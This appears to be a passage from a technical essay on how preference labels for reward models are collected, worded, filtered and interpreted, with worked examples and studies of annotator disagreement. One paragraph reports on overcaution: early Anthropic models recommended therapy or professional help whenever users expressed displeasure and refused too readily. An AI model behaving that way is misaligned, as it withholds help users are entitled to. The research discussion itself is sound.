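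The consistency filters in Skywork-Reward-V2 are a harder case because they start from existing labels. In the second stage, one filter keeps a pair unchanged if the current reward model gives its label a probability above 0.5, and sends the rest to language models for relabelling. Another keeps only labels that agree with a reward model trained on the human-checked pairs and with at least one further model. Suppose the collection holds 100 pairs like the car keys pair, with 60 labels for safety and 40 for autonomy, and the reward models correctly predict a 60% probability for safety. All 60 safety labels pass. If the other models also favour safety, the 40 autonomy labels are removed or switched to safety. The best-fitting score gap for the original labels is $\log(60/40)$, or 0.41. After filtering, no finite gap is best, because the loss keeps falling as the scores move further apart.

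Liu and colleagues later reversed the labels of discarded pairs and trained on those too, which raised the average score of their 8-billion-parameter model from 85.8 to 88.6. Many of the discarded labels were therefore probably mistakes, but the gain can't show that all of them were, because pairwise accuracy doesn't measure whether a model has become overconfident about a 60–40 split. In the first stage, language models had tagged pairs for how controversial they were, and annotators had separate guidelines for the controversial ones. In the second stage, about 5 million pairs passed the consistency check without such tags. Dropping annotators who contradict themselves, by contrast, need not remove minority views, since a person can hold one consistently.

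PLURAL keeps contested positions because its labels follow the survey answers, with no judge of overall quality in between. If a respondent thought that bribery was justifiable, or that men have more right to a job than women, the pairs favor that position. Agarwal and colleagues leave it to others to decide which of these positions a model should learn.

A developer could also use the scores that Wang and colleagues collect to make the opposite selection. To isolate a contested value, the developer could look for pairs with a large gap A and a gap B near zero, such as 9 against 4 for respecting the father's autonomy and 8 against 8 for overall quality. Judge B could not supply the label for such a pair, so the label would have to come from people or from a decision about which value should take priority.

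## Stating the value in the labelling question

An annotator who labels a contested pair is answering a question, and the wording of the question can change her answer. Take the two car-key responses in their original, closely matched form. Suppose the annotator thinks that the danger to other people outweighs the father's wish to keep driving. Under four different questions, she might label the pair like this:

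| Question | Her choice | What the question leaves her to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Which is better? | Safety-first | Which values count, and how much |
| Which is more helpful? | Autonomy-first, because the daughter can act on it without a family quarrel | Whom the response should help, and with what |
| Which is less harmful? | Safety-first, because a crash could kill someone | Whether losing one's independence is a harm |
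| Which better respects the father's autonomy? | Autonomy-first | Very little |

Her values are the same in every row, but the label flips three times. A second annotator, who considers the loss of independence a serious harm, might answer the third question differently. Only the fourth question would get nearly the same answer from everyone, including people who think the father should lose his keys today. The training data usually omit both the question and the annotator's reason, so a reward model's scores don't show which question its annotators answered.

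Annotators asked "Which is better?" also have to fill in missing facts. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) borrow a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, who called a value judgement "basic" if it is supposed to hold in all conceivable circumstances. They argue that many, perhaps most, preference labels are non-basic. The better answer to a medical question, for example, may depend on whether the user is a doctor. The paper cites agreement rates between annotators as low as about 65%. One annotator may picture a father who once forgot where he had parked, and another a father who drove through a red light last week. Their labels can then differ even if they weigh independence and safety the same way.

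### Separate questions for separate values

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected HH-RLHF, its dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, using two labelling questions. For the helpful half, crowdworkers asked a model for help with any text-based task, saw two responses at each turn and picked the more helpful and honest one. For the harmless half, they tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour and picked the more *harmful* one, which becomes the rejected response in training. The first round produced 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Later rounds added 74,000 on helpfulness and only 2,000 on harmlessness.

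The researchers divided "better" into two concepts but did not define them, and for the most part "let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". On a sample of comparisons, crowdworkers and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time.

Reward models trained mainly on one half of the data did much worse than chance on the other, because the response that helps most with a bank robbery is also the most harmful. Models trained on both halves learned to favour helpful responses to ordinary requests and polite refusals of harmful ones, and larger models were less affected by changes in the proportions of the two. The prompts probably made this easier, because a request for a bank robbery plan looks so unlike a request for a cover letter that a model can infer which question the annotator was answering.

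The car keys prompt contains no such clue. Suppose 95% of annotators choose the autonomy-first response when asked about the father's autonomy, and 95% choose the safety-first response when asked about protecting other people. If a developer merges equal numbers of both labels, the reward model learns a 50% probability for each response and a score gap of zero. With twice as many safety labels, the probability of the safety-first response becomes $(2 \times 0.95 + 0.05)/3 = 0.65$, and the gap becomes $\log(0.65/0.35)$, or 0.62. The number of labels collected for each question then determines how the model weighs autonomy against safety, perhaps without anyone choosing that weighting.

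Merging caused a different problem at Anthropic, where early policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai, Jones and colleagues think that training had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough. Refusing is easy to learn, and because workers had picked the more harmful response at each turn, the data contained few examples of a sophisticated reply to a harmful request. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem. The researchers advised others to have workers choose the better response rather than the more harmful one.

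In a later Anthropic project, *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) changed the question, telling the crowdworkers who compared their finished models to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. The model trained on both the helpfulness and harmlessness data was still rated more harmless than the one trained only for helpfulness, but by a much smaller margin than in the earlier project. The researchers think this is because the new instruction penalised the refusals that the older question had rewarded. But they had also changed their supplier of crowdworkers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the wording.

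### Ratings, reasons and ordered criteria

Developers can also ask for several judgements of the same pair. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), annotators first rated each response on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose one of six graded preferences, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and explained their choice in writing. They could not declare a tie, though they could reject both responses as too bad to compare.

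The preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. But when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases, so the preferences reflected something the ratings did not. All five ratings could be equal for the car keys pair, because none of them concerns autonomy or the safety of third parties. The value judgement would then appear only in the graded preference, and only the written reason would identify it.

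The reasons make the labels easier to interpret, but they did not make reward models more accurate. On RewardBench, a test of pairwise judgement, a model trained to write a justification before its verdict scored 88.1, while one trained to give only the verdict scored 90.0. The project's best model, which outputs a score, reached 94.1.

Three to five people labelled most pairs. The researchers averaged the three most similar preferences for each pair, then discarded the pair if those three were more than two points apart or if their average rounded to zero. Suppose five annotators give the car keys pair −2, −2, 1, 2 and 2, where positive numbers favour autonomy. The three most similar are 1, 2 and 2, so the pair enters the dataset as a win for autonomy with strength 2, and both votes for safety are discarded. These steps left 7,118 pairs and raised agreement from 0.49 to 0.88 on weighted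 kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The higher figure measures consistency among the remaining labels only, so it does not show that annotators came to agree.

An ordered list of criteria avoids averaging. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) uses one for questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Four language models answered 100 questions, each with six different sets of retrieved legal passages. A judge model labelled whether each response attempted an answer, whether the passages supported it, whether it was correct and whether it was complete. The rule compares two responses on these four points in that order, and the first difference decides which one is preferred. If the passages don't contain the answer, only the first point counts, and the response that declines to answer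 is preferred.

Four responses make six pairs, which gives 3,600 comparisons over all questions and sets of passages. Only 1,220 produced a preference, and the researchers discarded the rest as ties. When they rebuilt the pairs using other judge models, 91.7% kept the same preferred response and 1.2% reversed. They also know which criterion decided each pair. But the rule did not remove confounders. Chosen and rejected responses differed in length, and balancing the lengths substantially improved the trained models.

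With an ordered list, any difference on a higher criterion outweighs all differences on lower ones. If "protects other road users" comes before "respects the father's autonomy", the safer response wins however much independence he loses, and reversing the order reverses the label. Coarse categories make the ordering less strict, because if both responses count as "safe enough", they tie on safety, and autonomy decides. The developer then makes much of the value judgement by deciding what counts as "safe enough".

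### Labelling by written principles

A developer can also give a written principle to an AI labeller. *Constitutional AI* used human labels for helpfulness but took all its harmlessness labels from a language model. The model received a conversation, a principle and two responses marked A and B, and the researchers recorded the probabilities it gave to the answers "A" and "B". If these were 0.6 and 0.2, rescaling them to sum to 1 would give 0.75 and 0.25. The reward model trains towards those proportions, so the best gap between its scores for the two responses is $\log(0.75/0.25)$, or 1.10. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues found that these soft labels worked much better than recording a full win for the more probable answer.

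The researchers wrote 16 principles, in what they call a fairly ad hoc way, and drew one at random for each comparison. One principle asks for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The labeller produced 182,831 comparisons, which they mixed with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness. Varying the principle made the reward model more robust than using the same one throughout. The random draw also means chance determines which principle applies to the car keys pair. A principle about politeness and one about danger could easily produce opposite labels.

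Later work used more specific wording. In *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), the prompt for the AI labeller splits "harmful" into three questions: whether a response is offensive or discriminatory, whether it aids a dangerous or illegal act, and whether it gives "sensitive or consequential advice without modesty or care". Only the last question clearly applies to the car keys case. It would count against a response that bluntly ordered the daughter to take the keys, but it covers only how to give the advice, not which value should take priority.

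Researchers also began to test which principles work. *C3AI* (2025) compared principles with human choices in five datasets. Principles that described desirable behaviour matched those choices better than principles that named a character trait or something to avoid. This suggests that "offer the father a say in what happens next" should work better than "be respectful" or "don't be paternalistic". *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) found that principles a model wrote for itself barely improved its judgements. Filtering those principles raised accuracy on difficult chat comparisons by about two to four points over using them unfiltered. Good wording helps a labeller apply a principle but doesn't settle what to do when two principles conflict.

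*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) distinguishes three cases. If all the principles favour the same response, they determine the label. If none favours either response, the labeller may choose either, and no principle can explain the choice. If at least two conflict, the labeller has to decide which takes priority. A constitution that contains both "protect third parties" and "respect autonomy" puts the car keys pair in this third case. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) objects that "be helpful and harmless" likewise states a conflict without resolving it. He also argues, following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, that there may be no correct weights. Even someone who rejects that view has to set some priority to get a label. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) notes that if annotators repeatedly favour helpfulness over a competing principle, helpfulness has the higher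 priority in practice, whatever the written list contains.

### Inferring the principles behind existing labels

If annotators' priorities show only in their choices, researchers can try to work backwards from the choices to principles. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, do this in five steps:

1. A language model looks at labelled pairs and proposes principles that could explain each choice.
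2. An algorithm groups similar principles.
3. It keeps one from each group at random.
4. A language model applies each principle to the pairs, noting which response it favours or that it is irrelevant.
5. The researchers drop principles that don't help predict the labels or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs, and rank the others by correct minus incorrect predictions.

The top principles form a constitution, and the test is whether a language model that follows it can reproduce labels it has not seen. In one experiment, Findeis and colleagues reversed the human labels in a public dataset, so that the worse response counted as chosen. The model agreed with 27% of the reversed labels without a constitution and 66% with one inferred from only 65 pairs. A constitution brought no gain on the original labels, since the model's own judgement already matched them well.

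A constitution can predict the labels without containing the annotators' reasons, because different lists of principles can predict the same labels equally well. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) adds that a list of principles is not yet a rule for making decisions. Suppose the list for the car keys pair is "protect other people", "give the father a say" and "avoid giving orders". The first principle favours the safety-first response and the other two favour the autonomy-first response. A majority vote picks the autonomy-first response. A rule that follows the principle with the best record on past labels picks the safety-first response if that principle is "protect other people".

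Clifford and colleagues measured how much this matters, using six language models and three preference datasets. With the principles held fixed, a language model judge and a majority vote chose the same response only 73% of the time. When two models both considered a single principle relevant, they agreed on which response it favoured about 73% of the time, compared with about 81% when the same model repeated the task. Some of this disagreement is therefore noise, but some comes from different readings of the same words.

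The judge reproduced 64.5% of the held-out labels and the majority vote 60.7%. Clifford and colleagues suggest that the judge does better partly because it fills gaps in the list with its own preferences. If so, the list explains less than the judge's accuracy implies. Rewriting weak principles using examples where they had failed raised agreement between the two methods to 78% and nearly closed the gap in accuracy, with the judge at 65.5% and the vote at 64.6%. About a third of the labels still remained unexplained.

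### Principles from stated reasons and values

Asking people for their reasons removes some of this guesswork. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the HelpSteer2 data. A user wrote, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both responses asked what this meant, and the annotator preferred the longer one. A model given only the choice might infer a principle about detail. But the annotator wrote that the shorter response, which asked the user to rephrase "in English", seemed snarky and dismissive.

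Bell and colleagues built two constitutions of ten principles each. They derived one by applying inverse constitutional AI to the choices in HelpSteer2. The other draws half its principles from HelpSteer2 annotators' written reasons and half from statements in PRISM, a dataset with about 1,500 participants from 75 countries. Before talking to any model, PRISM participants had described in their own words the principles AI should follow.

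The researchers recruited 101 people online. Fifty-one compared the two constitutions as wholes, and 41 of them personally preferred the one based on reasons and values to the one based on choices. Forty preferred it for governing AI behaviour across the US population. On moral grounding, 43 preferred it, 2 preferred the other and 6 saw no difference. The remaining 50 people each rated six single principles, three from each constitution, without seeing the full lists. Their ratings did not show the same advantage. Average personal agreement was 4.44 out of 5 for principles from reasons and values and 4.57 for principles from choices, a difference within the margin of error. The largest difference, on fairness, favoured the principles from choices.

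Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts, but a simpler explanation also fits their data. Almost any single principle sounds reasonable, so ratings bunch near the top of the scale, and people who read one item from a list can't tell what the list omits. People who saw both lists could notice that one dealt mostly with style. They cited factual accuracy most often as the reason for their preference, yet the principle about it ranked only tenth of 20 when people rated principles one at a time. All 70 answers that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the constitution based on reasons and values.

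The experiment cannot show how much the written reasons contributed, because the winning constitution also drew on PRISM, which may matter more. Fairness came up in 11.5% of the PRISM statements but in only 0.7% of the HelpSteer2 reasons, since people comparing two ordinary responses seldom have cause to mention it. Bell and colleagues also trained one model on each constitution and gave both models 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The model whose constitution drew on reasons and values made harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of its responses, compared with 37% for the other model.

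### Giving the criterion to the reward model

These methods all use the criterion to produce a label but usually leave it out of the reward model's input. Including it changes the score from $r(x,y)$ to $r(x,z,y)$, where $z$ is a criterion or other context. The same response can then win under "respect the father's autonomy" and lose under "protect other road users" without the two labels contradicting each other.

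Pitis and colleagues built a dataset to test whether reward models use such context. GPT-4 Turbo wrote more than 20,000 examples in matched pairs. Both examples in a pair have the same prompt and responses, but their contexts differ and reverse the preference. In one pair, the prompt requests an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One criterion calls for nutritional and historical facts, and the other calls for the economic impact. A model that ignores the context can get only half of the examples right. The researchers also wrote longer scenarios that imply what the user needs without stating a criterion. In a blind check of 100 examples, people agreed with at least 95% of the labels for each kind of context.

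They then fine-tuned an existing 7-billion-parameter reward model on this data together with ordinary preference pairs. The table shows the percentage of labels each model matched. The last column comes from a different test, which added an instruction to score bad responses higher, so lower numbers are better.

| Model | No context | Criterion | Scenario | Told to prefer bad responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
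| Original reward model | 51.0 | 86.7 | 74.9 | 64.8 |
| Fine-tuned reward model | 51.1 | 98.5 | 96.2 | 51.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2 | 90.1 | 74.8 | 39.3 |

Even the original reward model made good use of a short criterion. But in the last test, these models were instructed to prefer bad responses. Without that instruction they matched between 72% and 78% of the labels, so following it fully would have lowered the match to between 22% and 28%. None came close, which suggests that a reward model's general standard of quality can override an explicit criterion.

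Someone still has to choose the context. Pitis and colleagues separate that problem from the problem of scoring correctly once the context is known. Let $\Delta_c$ be the correct score gap between two responses under the right context $c$, and let $\hat\Delta_c$ and $\hat\Delta_{\hat c}$ be the model's gaps under the right context and under the one it received. Then

$$|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}| \;\le\; |\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c| + |\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|$$

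Suppose autonomy is the right criterion and the autonomy-first response should score 2 points higher than the other response. The model scores it 1.5 points higher under the autonomy criterion but 1 point lower under a safety criterion. If the model is given the safety criterion, the total error is 3 points, of which 0.5 comes from imperfect scoring and 2.5 from the wrong criterion. Better training on contextual labels reduces only the scoring error. The context can also describe the user's own values, which leaves the choice of criterion to the user.

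*RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) later tested many more kinds of criteria. The researchers wrote 200 principles about logic, content, structure, style and tone, such as avoiding jargon, and used 50 of them in a benchmark equivalent to 31,806 preference pairs. Four language models ranked the responses, and the researchers kept only the rankings that two human checkers both accepted. They report that existing reward models generalised poorly to new principles, and that a model they trained to reason about a stated principle before scoring did better. *RLBFF* (2025) introduced a smaller benchmark of faults such as repetition or missing information, which also keeps only labels on which three annotators agreed. High scores on such tests would show that a reward model can follow a clear instruction, but would be weaker evidence that it can apply "respect the father's autonomy"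 in cases where people disagree about what that requires.

### Who makes the value choice

Narrow criteria make labels more consistent. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), one group of annotators said whether they personally found posts hateful, and another used detailed guidelines to judge whether posts met the criteria for hate speech. Agreement (kappa) was 0.20 in the first group and 0.78 in the second. A control group with little prescriptive instruction reached 0.15, so the higher agreement came from the detailed guidelines. The annotators classified single posts, so the size of the effect may differ for preference pairs, but there is no obvious reason why its direction would change.

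The second group had applied the guideline writers' view of what is hateful, rather than coming to agree on one themselves. Similarly, if 95% of annotators agree on which response better respects the father's autonomy, that is good evidence that the response does so, but not that autonomy should prevail. A developer who trains only on that question has already made the value choice, and the high agreement can make the choice look like a consensus. If annotators are asked "which is better?", they make the value choice, but nobody can tell from the labels which values they applied, and a different group might have chosen differently.

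Detailed guidelines lose little for criteria such as factual accuracy. For contested values, the better argument for a narrow question is that it puts the choice in writing, where other people can object to it. That works only if the developer also publishes how the criteria combine, including their order, the thresholds and the number of labels for each. Asking the public to approve the principles is not enough either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that most people will endorse an abstract principle such as "respect autonomy" without having a considered view of it, and that their answers may depend on the wording. Their approval would mean little unless they had seen what the principles imply for cases like the car keys. Bell and colleagues describe their own constitutions only as candidates, which the people affected should discuss and ratify before anyone trains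 a model on them.

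## Why annotators disagree with each other and with themselves

Suppose five annotators compare the two car-key responses. Three choose the safety-first response and two choose the autonomy-first one. The two minority labels look identical in the dataset, but each has at least four possible causes.

The annotator may have made an error, for example by overlooking the advice to arrange lifts for the father. She may have had no settled opinion, and chosen autonomy because her own grandfather happened to come to mind. She may have read the criterion differently from the others, taking "better" to mean better for the daughter's relationship with her father. Or she may have read everything carefully, understood the question as the others did, and simply given the father's independence more weight. Each case calls for something different from the developer:

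| Source of the label | If she labels the pair again | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Error | She will probably correct it | Fix or discard the label, and make careful reading easier |
| No settled opinion | Her choice may change | Treat the label as weak evidence, or let her say she has no view |
| Different reading of the criterion | She will choose the same response | Reword the question |
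| Different values | She will choose the same response | Keep both views in the data and decide openly which should prevail |

Asking annotators the same question again shows which of their choices are settled, but not whether they disagree with each other because they read the question differently or because they hold different values. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale. When they rated a pair again later, in reversed order, every new rating was within one point of the old one. They agreed with each other much less. Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.61 for similarity of form and only 0.33 for similarity of meaning. Annotators probably interpreted "similar in meaning" differently, and a retest would not have flagged any of them as unreliable.

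Some errors show up in how people read. De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, blurred the text of 1,000 pairs from HH-RLHF's helpfulness data, so that annotators had to uncover it with the mouse. Three people labelled each pair. They often skipped the ends of responses. If the autonomy-first response mentions the driving assessment only in its last paragraph, some annotators will compare the responses without having read about the assessment. Annotators who reread tended to agree more with the others, while long reading times and frequent switching between sections were associated with lower agreement. The long reading times look more like indecision than carelessness, so discarding only the fastest labels would miss many of the unreliable ones.

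### Asking the same person again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest of pairwise choices. Participants compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called a response "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, that difference could be chance. The form also allowed ties, so some of the 24 changes may have been moves to "about the same" rather than reversals.

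A simple model shows what 68% would mean for a reward model. Ignore ties, and assume that each person has a favourite in every pair, which she picks with probability $p$ each time, independently of what she did before. The chance that two of her choices match is

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

which is 0.68 when $p = 0.8$. A reward model that always identified her favourite would then match 80% of her labels, and no model could do better. This ceiling comes from one person's inconsistency alone, before anyone disagrees with anyone else.

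Those participants were mostly judging how useful an answer was to them. For value-laden choices, the best retests come from studies of kidney transplants. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) asked participants which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients came back in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled. In the larger of two studies, with 82 people, participants made their usual choice on average over 99% of the time for three pairs designed to be easy, and 86 to 88% of the time for three controversial pairs. By the formula above, someone who makes her usual choice 86% of the time will give matching answers on two random occasions 76% of the time, which is the figure to compare with the earlier 68%.

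Accidental clicks explain very little of this disagreement. Participants saw a confirmation window after each choice, and they went back to change the choice less than 2% of the time.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time. They were most consistent when one patient was better on seven of eight features, and less consistent when the features were evenly split. They also changed their answers more often if they considered many features or deliberated for longer. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the changes are not just random noise. But the link with difficulty is weak evidence for this, because the Bradley-Terry model predicts that chance alone will produce more reversals when two options have almost the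 same score.

Some of the changes in participants' answers may have been improvements. Many participants relied on fewer features in later sessions. They may have been getting tired, in which case a developer should trust their earlier answers, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the later answers are better. Keswani and colleagues found that the choices alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and recommend collecting people's reasons as well. People whose choices are less stable are also harder to predict. When the researchers fitted a separate Bradley-Terry model to each person's choices, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 least stable participants than for the 147 most stable.

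### Is there a preference to measure?

Developers usually treat each label as a possibly noisy record of what the annotator prefers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should first check whether the annotator had a preference to record. The paper draws on sixty years of survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost random answers when interviewers repeated a political question months later. Later work suggested that this happens because people hold a mixture of considerations on a topic and answer from whichever ones the question brings to mind.

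Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' responses into four types. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference but must answer anyway, and they would exclude it or give it less weight. A constructed preference is one the annotator forms on the spot. It contains some information about her values but may not carry over to another context, so they recommend asking better questions and interpreting the answers cautiously. A measurement artefact comes from a failure of the task, such as an annotator not reading the response, and calls for a better task or better screening. Only the fourth type, genuine preferences, should go into training unchanged. Non-attitudes and constructed preferences both fall under "no settled opinion" in the table above, and they are hard to tell apart.

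Ghafouri and colleagues used two datasets to measure how often people rate similar texts inconsistently. In PRISM, participants score responses on a 100-point scale, and in PluriHarms, 100 annotators rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. The researchers used a language model's embeddings to find pairs of similar texts rated by the same person, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

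Both figures include differences that may be sensible. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs had identical responses, so in the other 71 the participant may have been reacting to a real difference. In PluriHarms, 392 of the 673 observations came from prompts that the researchers thought deserved different ratings. Of the remaining 281, which compared prompts they considered equivalent, 29% differed by more than 15 points. An appendix to the PRISM paper also reports 43,933 similar pairs at nominally the same threshold, 55% of them inconsistent, and the paper does not explain why the two counts are so far apart.

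The strictest test used 44 PRISM cases in which the same person had rated the same response to the same prompt from the same model, with scores at least 15 points apart. One participant rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which one can see as balanced or as evasive. A third gave 47 and then 1 to a response that merely repeated the question. The researchers classified the cases by hand:

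| Content | Cases | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Measurement artefact | Genuine but unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, such as greetings | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matters of opinion or taste | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Value-laden | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Writing and other set tasks | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 44 | 25 | 14 | 4 | 1 |

Only four of the 44 cases were value-laden, and none of those was a non-attitude, so the headline result that 57% were non-attitudes is about greetings and facts. The researchers classified a case as a non-attitude largely when they could not imagine anyone having a stable preference about such content, so the link between content and type is partly a result of how they classified the cases. They also looked only at inconsistent ratings, so the 44 cases can't show what share of all ratings are non-attitudes.

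Ghafouri and colleagues argue that these failures are common for the value judgements that matter most for alignment, but their PRISM cases don't establish this. The kidney studies support part of the claim, since people changed their minds much more about hard moral choices than about easy ones. They still made their usual choice most of the time.

### When the wording changes

People may also judge the same thing differently depending on how it is worded. Ghafouri and colleagues cite the classic example, in which a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate" lead to different choices. Framing could easily affect judgements of the car-key responses too. "Take away his keys" and "help him retire from driving" can describe the same plan, but an annotator who values autonomy may well mark down only the first.

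PluriHarms tests whether annotators agree with themselves by having them rate three pairs of equivalent prompts. In one pair, both prompts ask how to make a nuclear reactor run dangerously hard. The first asks how to override the boron controls and raise reactivity quickly while ignoring alarms, and the second asks how to maximise power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. One annotator rated the first 100 for harm and the second 0, and nearly a quarter of annotators rated the two versions more than 30 points apart. That share was 22% for two questions about finding weaknesses in an app, 5% for two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs, and 16.7% over all three pairs.

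One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the reactor pair is debatable. Annotators on average rated the first version 15 points more harmful, and someone could reasonably find a request to ignore alarms more reckless than one to maximise power. That can't explain a drop from 100 to 0. The four other pairs test attention more clearly, because in each, one prompt was worse than the other. In one pair, for example, one prompt asked for a scene of children tormenting a stray cat, and the other for days of abuse, with the animal's injuries described. In 7.9% of these observations, the annotator rated the worse prompt as less harmful by more than 15 points.

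The researchers also ran a small survey of 15 people with two pairs of reworded prompts. Average ratings shifted by 17.7 points between versions, and the shift was statistically significant for one of the pairs. Yet only two participants (about 13%) changed their own rating by 15 points or more. These results are hard to reconcile, and neither is strong evidence with such a small sample.

Rewording a question does not always matter. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), 30 new participants judged the probability of statements using a slightly reworded question. Their average answers correlated at 0.97 with the originals, compared with 0.98 for another new group that saw the original wording. But these averages could hide individual changes in opposite directions, and probability is better defined than harm. For labels about values, the safest conclusion is that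 wording strongly affects some people's judgements of some items, and nobody yet has a good estimate of how many.

### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistency affects the final labels. They could not use retests for this, because each PluriHarms annotator had rated a prompt only once. Instead they grouped the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme:

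$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of her ratings within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of as many of her ratings drawn at random}}$$

A ratio near 1 means that an annotator's ratings within a theme vary as much as a random selection of her ratings. Most annotators had ratios below 1, so they rated prompts on the same theme more consistently than prompts chosen at random.

Annotators in the half with the lower ratios rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. The researchers then simulated panels of five annotators and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. Removing the high-ratio annotators flipped the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. An appendix lists 17 flipped prompts for panels of low-ratio annotators and 11 for panels of high-ratio annotators, but does not explain how these counts produce the 18.6% figure.

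The ratio is a doubtful measure of inconsistency, because the prompts within a theme differ. An annotator who rates the mild prompt about the cat 20 and the graphic one 90 raises her ratio, while one who rates both 95 lowers hers, although the first has made the finer distinction. This could also explain part of the gap in average ratings, because someone who finds everything in a theme extremely harmful will hardly vary within it. So the 18.6% shows that the choice of annotators changes many majority labels, but not that the removed annotators were the unreliable ones.

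Ghafouri and colleagues also did not train a reward model on the filtered ratings, and they describe the effect of filtering on reward models as an open question. All their evidence comes from ratings, whereas reward models mostly learn from pairwise choices. If someone scores two responses 60 and 50 on Monday and 80 and 70 on Thursday, both ratings have risen by 20 points but her preference hasn't changed.

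The most serious objection to Ghafouri and colleagues' approach is that statisticians can already model unreliable annotators. They can add parameters to the Bradley-Terry model for each annotator's reliability and each item's difficulty, and estimate from the data how much weight each label should get. On this view, an annotator who picks A three times out of four has a weak preference for A, and it is reasonable to train on that preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences, but reply that the four types of response need different treatment, which extra noise parameters don't provide. They also argue that inconsistency is not symmetric noise, because inconsistent annotators were more lenient about harm.

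The first reply is stronger. If each person labels each pair only once, a model can't distinguish a population of undecided people from one divided evenly between two firm opinions. Both produce a 50–50 split, and only asking the same people about the same pair again would separate them. The second reply depends on the doubtful ratio, and a model with a separate leniency parameter for each annotator could handle that kind of bias.

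Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 annotation project would add only $250 to the cost. They suggest repeating 15 to 20 items per annotator, with at least 20 other items between the two appearances of each. Screening annotators in advance would not work as well, because age, education, politics and the other traits they examined predicted almost none of the variation in their ratio.

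### What annotators disagree about

Disagreement between people is easier to observe if developers keep the individual labels. Most public datasets have only one label per pair or publish only the merged result. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual labels of two datasets from their creators. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs. For HelpSteer2, the researchers counted the response with the higher helpfulness rating as preferred.

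In 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators preferred opposite responses and at least one preference was more than slight.

The researchers then read samples of diverging pairs and worked out why people might have disagreed. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%:

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
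| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Factual errors or broken output | 14% | 24% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Whether to answer or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is capable of | 4% | 4% |

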